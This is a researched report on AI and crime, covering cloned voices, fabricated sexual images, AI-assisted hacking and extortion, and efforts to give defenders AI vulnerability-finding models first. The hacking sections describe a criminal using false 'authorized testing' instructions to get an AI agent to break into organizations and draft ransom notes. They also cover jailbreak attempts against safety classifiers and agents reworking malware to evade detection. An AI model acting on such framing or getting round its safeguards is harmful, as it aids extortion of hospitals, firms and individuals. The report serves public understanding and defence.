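Few companies had gone that far a year later. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American testing organization, found that four of six voice-cloning products it examined had no meaningful barrier to copying someone's voice without permission. Most of those four only asked the user to tick a box. Stronger rules would stop casual misuse, as Photoshop's banknote detector does. But criminals can download open models and run them on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request.

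### Phone networks and robocalls

Criminals often also fake the number on the victim's screen, and a familiar number makes a cloned voice more believable. An American system called STIR/SHAKEN can help counter this. The caller's phone company signs each call to vouch for the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. Large carriers have had to use the system on the internet-based parts of their networks since June 2021.

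The signature can get lost when a call passes through older equipment. It also proves only that the caller is entitled to use the number, so a criminal can still clone a voice and call from a properly registered phone. The system does not cover WhatsApp, where the approach to Fideuram's chairman began.

US regulators ruled on AI-generated voices in robocalls after a well-known abuse. In January 2024, according to GZERO Media, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a robocall in which an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. In February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers who use them in robocalls generally need the recipient's consent.

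The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and the company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. Fraudsters who hide abroad are unlikely to ask for consent or pay a fine. The rule is more useful against phone companies, because regulators can find them and revoke their licenses, and because they can stop thousands of calls at once.

### Extortion with fabricated sexual images

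In sexual extortion, or sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim sends money or more images. Criminals used to need a real image, which they generally got by posing as a romantic partner. With an AI image generator, they can make a fake one from an ordinary photograph on social media. Someone who has never taken or sent an intimate picture can therefore become a victim.

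The technique for fabricating such images was public well before their use in extortion became common. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornographic, nearly all made without the subject's consent. These images were already harming people, mostly women, even when no one demanded money.

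In June 2023, the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photographs into explicit images to extort people. It had seen an increase in reports of this since April, so the warning followed the attacks. In December 2025, it also warned about fake kidnappings, in which criminals alter a photograph of a supposed hostage to make relatives pay.

The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025 and referred more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such cases. The FBI does not say how many of the reports involved fabricated images. It counted 1,764 AI-related extortion complaints, but these include other kinds of threat, and many victims of fabricated images may never report them.

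Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm sextortion does. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 of the sextortion reports and lost $1.3 million, or about $115 per report. People over 60 filed 6,121 reports and lost $14.9 million, or about $2,400 per report. A teenage victim with no savings may still suffer more than an older one. In February 2025, a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after someone demanded $3,000 to keep a fabricated nude image of him private.

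Figures on abuse images also need careful reading. NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. But Amazon filed the vast majority of the 2025 reports after checking data it had gathered to train AI models, so those reports are little evidence of how many new images criminals made. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, has clearer evidence of growth. Its analysts identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024.

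### Matching images across platforms

Victims can sometimes block an image before anyone publishes it. They use a free service that calculates a short code, called a hash, from the image on their own phone or computer. The service sends the code, but not the image, to participating platforms, which compare it with the codes of images that users upload. These hashes change little when someone resizes or compresses the image, so platforms can also recognize near copies.

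Microsoft helped develop this kind of matching in 2009 to find known images of child abuse. StopNCII, a service for adults, opened in December 2021. NCMEC opened Take It Down, a service for people who were under 18 in the picture, in February 2023. Both were running before the FBI warned about fabricated images in June 2023, and they work as well on fabricated images as on real ones.

Matching is therefore the closest thing to an anticipatory defense in this case, but it is only partial. A victim needs a copy of the image to create its hash, and some criminals only describe what they claim to have. Websites that don't take part won't block anything, and platforms can't check messages that only the sender and recipient can read. A criminal with an image generator also isn't limited to a stolen photograph and can make a new picture whose hash is not on any list.

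### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law with the same name as NCMEC's service, took effect on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fabricated ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a minor. Threatening to publish a fabricated image is also a crime, so prosecutors can charge an extortionist who never carries out the threat.

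Platforms had another year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to offer a simple way to request an image's removal. They must take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply.

Civil liberties groups argue that the deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful material. A small website may not have time to check whether a complaint is honest, and deleting the picture is safer. The law has no specific penalty for false requests. The law's supporters reply that an intimate image can spread to thousands of people within hours, so a slower process would often come too late. Both points are sound, and a penalty for knowingly false requests would answer part of the objection without delaying honest requests.

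The Act is better suited to combating public humiliation than extortion. Extortionists often threaten to send the picture directly to the victim's family or classmates, and the removal duty does not cover email. Many also work from abroad, where American prosecutors can't easily reach them. The law also came late, more than seven years after deepfake pornography appeared on Reddit, and the platforms' duties began a year after that.

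### Bans on the tools

Some governments have also targeted the software. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which outlaws devices for stealing cars, also makes it a crime to possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate sexual images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In December 2025, the British government said it would also ban "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

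A ban on tools built to create images of child abuse is easier to justify than many technology bans, because these tools have no lawful users. The ban also lets police act before anyone uses a tool against a particular child. App stores and payment companies can cut off a nudification business faster than a court can convict its owners, and a clear law gives them a reason to do so.

General-purpose generators are harder to deal with because most people use them lawfully. In early January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs posted on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature only after regulators in several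 countries objected. xAI could have tested for this misuse before release, since nudification apps had made such images for years.

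## Hacking and data extortion by criminals using AI

University College London's 2020 ranking of AI crimes also placed large-scale blackmail in its top group, and by 2025 criminals were using AI to commit it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one such criminal, who broke into organizations, stole their data and threatened to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

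The criminal used Claude Code, an AI agent that can write programs and run commands. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, collected passwords inside networks it helped the criminal enter, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted a ransom note for each victim. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in bitcoin, with deadlines of two or three days.

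All of these steps were familiar, but Anthropic was worried because one person could do the work of a whole team. The criminal had also given Claude a standing instruction file that described the break-ins as authorized security testing. This kind of lie is hard to detect because companies do hire testers who use the same methods to break into their networks.

The attacker did not encrypt anything, so backups would not have helped the victims. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and shared technical details with other companies, but only after the thefts. It did not report how many victims paid, so the demands do not show how much the attacker earned.

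### The first criminal zero-day developed with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. Several well-known criminals had teamed up to attack many organizations at once. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password, in a popular tool for managing computers over the web, but the criminals would still have needed a valid username and password for each target.

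Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The program was laid out like a textbook example, with long explanatory notes and detailed help menus. It also gave the flaw a severity score that the AI had made up.

These traces are good evidence that AI wrote the program, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. Google based that second conclusion partly on the type of flaw. A programmer had written in an exception that wrongly treated something as trusted. Ordinary scanning tools tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and mishandled input. Language models are good at detecting when one part of a program defeats the purpose of another, but a skilled person could also have found this flaw.

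The criminals made errors that probably interfered with the exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google discovered the plan and told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. Google says its discovery "may have prevented" the attacks. If so, the patch came in time only because Google happened to find the exploit first.

John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, thinks that for every AI-developed zero-day investigators can identify, there are probably many more. This is plausible but hard to check, because a more careful criminal would delete the notes and the invented score.

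### ShinyHunters and other cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for access keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, an attacker used a single stolen token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

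A Russian-speaking extortionist stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The attacker had previously targeted hotel-booking and financial platforms, then turned to AI companies. After finding one method that worked, the attacker tried it on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

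Criminals also steal access to AI. When ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's AI keys, they used the victim's account to run further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to be the victim's own. This makes it harder for an AI company to stop criminals by banning their accounts.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable it had found, so they are not typical. None depended on a technique new to defenders. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive messages, and people still chose the targets and handled the money.

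AI has therefore changed the cost of these attacks more than their methods. Suppose a small firm has a 15 percent chance of paying $20,000 to keep its stolen data private, the rate at which victims paid in Coveware's data-theft cases in mid-2026. An attack on the firm then brings in $3,000 on average. A gang that spends $5,000 on labor for each break-in would lose money, but someone whose AI agents can do the job for $500 would profit.

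### The surge of October 2026

Security companies call October 2026 "Black October" because so many organizations reported breaches. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) draws on a survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported dramatic increases, with many putting the rise at 30 to 100 percent. On October 29, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June.

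The extortionists also had trouble keeping up. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that when one American company contacted its attackers to give in to their demands, they replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." That would make sense if agents were doing most of the break-ins while people still had to negotiate each ransom.

It is less clear how much of the surge was due to AI. The firms in the survey sell security services or insurance, and they compared October with different periods. Kobie (2026) notes in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that not all security companies agree that they are struggling. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, but the size of the theft is not evidence that AI carried it out.

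AI may also have contributed by uncovering flaws that criminals can exploit with ordinary tools once they know about them. Researchers had used it to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and several European governments took sites offline as a precaution on October 21.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online list compiled from published reports, better shows how AI's role is changing. Its last column counts attacks in which AI did at least part of the hacking itself, rather than just helping a person.

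| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI did some of the hacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

The list includes spies and political activists as well as criminals. Of its 289 cases, 146 are rated as confirmed, meaning that someone with direct knowledge, such as the AI company or the victim, has said that AI was used and given evidence. Only 57 cases have two or more independent publishers as sources. Some of the growth surely comes from people paying more attention to AI, and the list's makers warn that it includes only cases that somebody noticed and wrote up. Greater attention less easily explains why the share of cases in which AI did some of the hacking itself rose from 16 percent in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026.

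### Time to exploit

If attackers work faster, everyone else has less time to install patches. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures this as time to exploit, the number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The number is negative if the attack came first. Mandiant's average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an average of minus 7 for 2025 and concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

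The average could easily give the impression that patching has become pointless. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year. They exploit three of them 40 days before the patch and the other seven 10 days after it. The average is

(3 × −40 + 7 × 10) / 10 = −5 days

Yet anyone who installed every patch within a week would have been safe from attacks on seven of the ten flaws. If spies had secretly used one of the first three flaws for 340 days instead of 40, the average would drop to minus 35 days, but prompt patching would still work for the same seven. Mandiant's figure could be skewed in the same way because it covers spies as well as criminals. The share of flaws that attackers first exploit after the patch would be more useful to someone deciding how much effort to put into patching.

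AI can explain only a small part of the fall. The average dropped by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had happened by 2024. ChatGPT, the first widely used AI chatbot, did not appear until November 2022. Kutscher does not consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to ordinary human and organizational failures. The figure for 2026 will be a better test of AI's effect, because AI can now help attackers find unknown flaws and work out what a new patch fixes.

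Another of Mandiant's measures fell even more sharply without AI. Some criminals specialize in breaking into networks and then hand over access to a ransomware gang. The handover typically took more than eight hours in 2022 but 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the criminals who break in now often install the gang's software immediately.

### Hutchins on "machine speed"

Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who slowed the WannaCry outbreak, thinks the security industry greatly exaggerates the threat from AI. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his MalwareTech site in September 2026, he points out that attacks have spread at machine speed for decades. A language model is slow compared with SQL Slammer, a 2003 program that doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds.

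People still do much of the work in ransomware attacks. After breaking into one computer, they usually have to find their own way to the rest of the network. According to the security company CrowdStrike, criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first computer to another one or to a more powerful account. Hutchins accepts that they are getting faster, but notes that the time has been falling steadily since before ChatGPT. He thinks a simple program could automate most of this work without AI, and that criminals haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough.

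He also argues that most criminals have little reason to build anything with AI. They can rent malware, fraudulent email services or access to a company's network from other criminals, which usually costs less and works better. Publicity also exaggerates how much criminals use AI. News sites spent weeks covering PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware before it turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

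Hutchins is convincing about the history and the publicity. His claim that criminals have not adopted AI on a large scale is harder to assess, because it rests largely on what he has seen himself. Anthropic's cases show agents doing work that he says people mostly do by hand. But the 79 attacks listed for 2026 are few compared with the roughly 7,000 victims that the LockBit gang alone attacked in two years, even though one listed attack can have many victims. Attacks run by AI were probably real but uncommon when Hutchins wrote, a month before the October surge.

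### The simulated company network

Hutchins's evidence about what AI can do went out of date faster. He cited a British government test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a deliberately vulnerable network in three of ten attempts. He estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and said a criminal could hire several people for that.

On December 1, 2026, the same testers published results for a much harder network, Zero Energy, in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review. Its builders had not planted any way in, so a model had to find one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes'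 *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Conditions in the test favored the models. Nobody was monitoring the network, whereas a real company's security staff might notice an intruder within five hours. A setup error also gave the models a head start. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking, so a criminal using the public version would have to get around them.

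Criminals can switch to open models, though, so safeguards may not hold them back for long. In 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. The institute later found that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps in ability. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). In response to the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

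### Defenses that still stop an intruder

Criminals are mostly using AI to carry out familiar attacks, so existing defenses still work against them. These defenses were available before the 2025 extortion campaign, but many organizations had not installed them or had set them up badly.

The most dependable defenses take away what an intruder needs. Windows can keep stored passwords in a protected area that can't be read even by an attacker who controls the rest of the computer. It can also give every computer a different administrator password, so a stolen one doesn't open the others. Firewalls can separate computers that don't need to communicate, and administrators can avoid logging in to ordinary employees' machines, where an intruder might be waiting. Hutchins favors these measures because they work no matter how fast the attacker is.

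Alarms help only if somebody acts on them in time. If criminals need 29 minutes to spread and a company needs 30 to shut them out, an AI system that reads alarms instantly won't stop them in time. Hutchins recommends setting security software to disconnect a computer and lock its user's account as soon as it detects someone stealing passwords. This will sometimes interrupt an innocent employee's work, but losing the whole network would be much worse.

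Software that recognizes known malware is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Criminals could do the same. Kutscher therefore recommends looking for unusual behavior, such as an account that suddenly downloads large amounts of data, because even an intruder with well-disguised malware has to take the data.

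Patching is still worthwhile for the reasons in the worked example, and AI may help defenders do it faster. Companies should also protect their AI keys as carefully as their passwords, because criminals now look for them.

Ransomware gangs increasingly try to destroy backups before they lock anything, so Kutscher advises keeping backups in immutable storage and outside the company's main login system. A company can reduce what data thieves can take by limiting how many records each account can reach and deleting records it no longer needs. Both steps can also make records harder for the company's own staff to use.

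## Giving defenders AI tools before attackers have them

The AI models that help criminals break into networks can also help software makers find flaws in their own products. An AI company can give defenders a head start by letting them use a powerful new model before attackers have anything comparable. The head start protects people only if defenders find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch and get it installed before attackers gain similar tools and find the flaw too.

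For a flaw that defenders find on the first day, the requirement is

time to confirm + time to patch + time to install < length of the head start

Suppose attackers catch up after 150 days. A browser maker confirms a flaw in 5 days, writes a patch in another 15 and updates most users' browsers in another 30, finishing on day 50. A volunteer who maintains a free program hears about a flaw on day 40 and finishes the patch on day 110, but the companies that use the program take another 90 days to install it. They finish on day 200, which is 50 days too late. The browser maker would also be too late with a flaw it found on day 120.

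The deadline may also come sooner, because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. In 2008, software makers dealt with this by secretly preparing patches for a flaw in the internet's address system, but that was a single flaw, and AI gives defenders thousands to deal with at once.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI could find and patch software flaws by itself. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organizers planted flaws, mostly similar to past ones, in real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. Each team's system had about 143 hours to work without human help, with $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

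A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, such as a file that crashed the program, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything else. Slow answers earned less, and too many wrong ones lowered the score.

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched about four in five of the flaws they found, in an average of 45 minutes. DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some accounts report lower rates. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 patches for real flaws.

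DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but it counted any success as a task, including correctly judging someone else's bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending on computing and language models as $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. One good system would have cost less, because the seven teams were all working on the same flaws.

The contest was in some ways easier than it sounds. In laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws with ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. The AI systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, but missed some easy ones because of mundane failures. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the final.

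Checking the patches may be harder to automate. Zhang and colleagues spent about $340 in total to have two simple AI tools write patches for the planted flaws. A patch can pass automatic tests and still be wrong, so people had to check the results by hand, which took two person-weeks.

After the final, DARPA offered the teams bonuses for using their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 more flaws by March 2026. The final did not test whether anyone would install the patches.

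### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began a much larger effort to find flaws in real software. It had judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding and exploiting such flaws to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The company also offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

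Some of the flaws the model found were very old. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it that accepted a connection. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting a problem.

Anthropic's May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic had separately used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows what happened to the more serious findings from that search.

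| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that the model rated high or critical and people then checked | 1,752 | – |
| Real flaws | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Real flaws still rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | – |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 | 14.2% of those reported |

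The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overstated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones. The 530 reported flaws include 175 that went straight to maintainers with only the model's own rating, so not all of the 530 are among the 1,094 above them.

The low patching rate at that point was understandable. Coordinated disclosure usually gives maintainers 90 days before a flaw's details become public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also probably missed some patches, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

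But maintainers were overloaded. Many are volunteers, and they were already getting large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

### The figures for November

Anthropic also publishes a running count that includes less serious flaws. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May count in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count.

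| All severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch has doubled, but the 90-day window no longer explains why it is so low. By November 2, maintainers had had the first 1,596 reports for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, about 61 percent of the group would still have had no known patch.

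Some of these reports may not need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers, without an outside check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers also leave some real flaws alone, for example because the faulty code is not normally reachable. Anthropic's count doesn't separate either group from flaws that still need fixing.

Reports also wait in a long queue before they reach maintainers. Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed about one in six. The firms confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 reports to maintainers are recorded as coming through them. Some of the other flaws were already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. The company therefore holds details of many unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to a thief.

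### Makers that can fix their own software

Mozilla had a much better result. Anthropic reported that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with the help of Mythos Preview. An older Claude model had found fewer than a tenth as many in version 148. Mozilla controls the code, employs people to work on it and can send updates to its users.

Some of these flaws would not have been enough on their own for a criminal to take over a computer. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what a harmful page can do. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's account of the work, several of the bugs would help only an attacker who had already used another flaw to break into the sandbox. Fixing them is still worthwhile, because an attacker who needs two flaws fails if either one is missing.

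Other companies have also patched their own code quickly, fixing more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was already on sale. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they didn't have to go through outside volunteers.

These totals aren't directly comparable with the 14 percent for open-source flaws. Mozilla's 271 are flaws it both found and fixed, and nobody has said how many flaws the businesses found but left unpatched. Anthropic's update doesn't give the number of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws that had patches. Still, the contrast suggests that patching is slow mainly where the person who receives the report has little time and no budget.

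Firefox users can also install patches easily, by restarting the browser. But Mozilla puts each fix into its public code before releasing it to users, and an attacker can read the code in the meantime. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 fixes to one part of Firefox and found a median gap of 19 days between a fix appearing in the public code and its release. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly small updates to shorten this gap.

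Businesses typically take many weeks or months to fix a known flaw, but attackers with a strong model need far less time to exploit one. In one test, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### How long the head start lasted

The head start lasted less than five months for finding flaws and about seven months for carrying out whole attacks. In both cases, it ended when companies released similarly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

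| Date in 2026 | What became available |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview, for Glasswing partners only |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5, a similar model for the public, with safeguards against hacking |
| June 16 | GLM-5.2, an open-weight model |
| Around the end of August | GLM-5.3, an open-weight model |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model |

Fable 5 could have ended the head start in June, because it is at least as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for hacking requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress toward one in a short test. The safeguards probably preserved most of the head start, but a determined criminal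 may have found an unreported way past them.

The Chinese company Z.ai made both GLM models. The first, GLM-5.2, did not yet match Mythos. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, found that its hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards, at finding flaws. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. It was still well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on another test compared with Mythos 5's 78.0 percent, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Anthropic later described GLM-5.3's hacking abilities as comparable to those of its Mythos models and criticized its weak safeguards (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims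 popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

By November, an open-weight model could also carry out simulated break-ins about as well as Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. This result puts open models about five months behind Mythos 5. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the usual gap at four to seven months and described it as time for defenders to prepare.

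Normal patching barely fits into such a period. If a maintainer finishes a patch near the end of the 90-day limit, the finder usually waits about another 45 days before publishing details, so that people have time to install it, and the whole process can take about 135 days. A flaw that Anthropic reported on May 22 could therefore have remained unpatched on many computers until early October, about five weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic sent more than two-thirds of the reports in its November count after May 22.

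Attackers can still exploit individual flaws before good defenders fix them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it. A real criminal would also have had to get people to visit the page.

The head start was also never complete. Models that were already public could find many flaws, and in May 2026 Google caught criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believes they developed with AI. Defenders do get a new head start whenever a better model comes out, but mainly on the flaws that earlier models missed.

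Glasswing has probably led to defenses before attacks for some flaws in products such as Firefox, whose makers can patch and update them within weeks. Most of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's count have no known working defense yet.

### Who gets access

Anthropic at first chose who could use Mythos Preview. In June it expanded Glasswing from about 50 organizations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three access levels, each with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work than the public faces. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level.

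OpenAI has a similar system. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Google is a Glasswing partner, so it can use a rival's model to defend its own systems. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also helped run DARPA's contest.

Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start. It held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, then let anyone download it. Maintainers need about two weeks on average just to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, which leaves no time to check the report or install the patch. Z.ai also can't withdraw the model or ban people who misuse it, because users have their own copies.

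Restricted access leaves out most defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that defenders couldn't use the best model while attackers could run one nearly as capable in secret. He expects criminals to start selling access to open-weight models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Defenders who did have access could also lose it, as happened when Anthropic temporarily suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch.

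Anthropic replies that the partners' work protects many people outside the program. A hospital can't rewrite Windows, so it benefits more if Microsoft has the model than if the hospital does, as long as it installs the patches. This argument is less convincing for small software companies and volunteers, who have their own code to fix. Anthropic has offered free or easier access to some open-source maintainers and recommends its public models to everyone else.

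Wider access would also have drawbacks. Criminals already steal companies' AI keys, so each new member adds an account they could use to reach the model. Maintainers who couldn't keep up with one company's reports would have received reports from many more companies. The case for selective access was fairly strong in April but weakened with each open-weight release, because the rules increasingly restricted only people who were willing to follow them.

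Open-weight models can help the defenders who were left out, and they are cheap. An attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. For this reason, Lambert thinks open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders, though he has been less confident about this since the wave of serious flaws and break-ins in October.

### Schneier's criticism

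In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and found something "fishy" about the May figures. He complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust its totals without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

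Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would have helped attackers. It instead published a hash of each finding's written details, so that when it releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed them. But a hash can't show that a flaw is real or serious, so in June outsiders still had to take most of the totals on trust.

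Some outside checks supported Schneier's caution. In an early search of CVE, the public catalog of software flaws, VulnCheck found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic. Only 40 credited its researchers, and one explicitly credited Glasswing. By November, there were 230 CVE records for Anthropic's findings, and the company had published details of many flaws that had patches. This partly addresses the complaint about openness, but the partners' much larger total remains mostly unexplained.

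VulnCheck also found several cases in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. The maintainer or another researcher may have found the flaw first, as happened with one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Anthropic's count of patches may therefore include some that its reports didn't prompt. These overlaps also suggest that attackers could find the same flaws, which is why defenders need to hurry.

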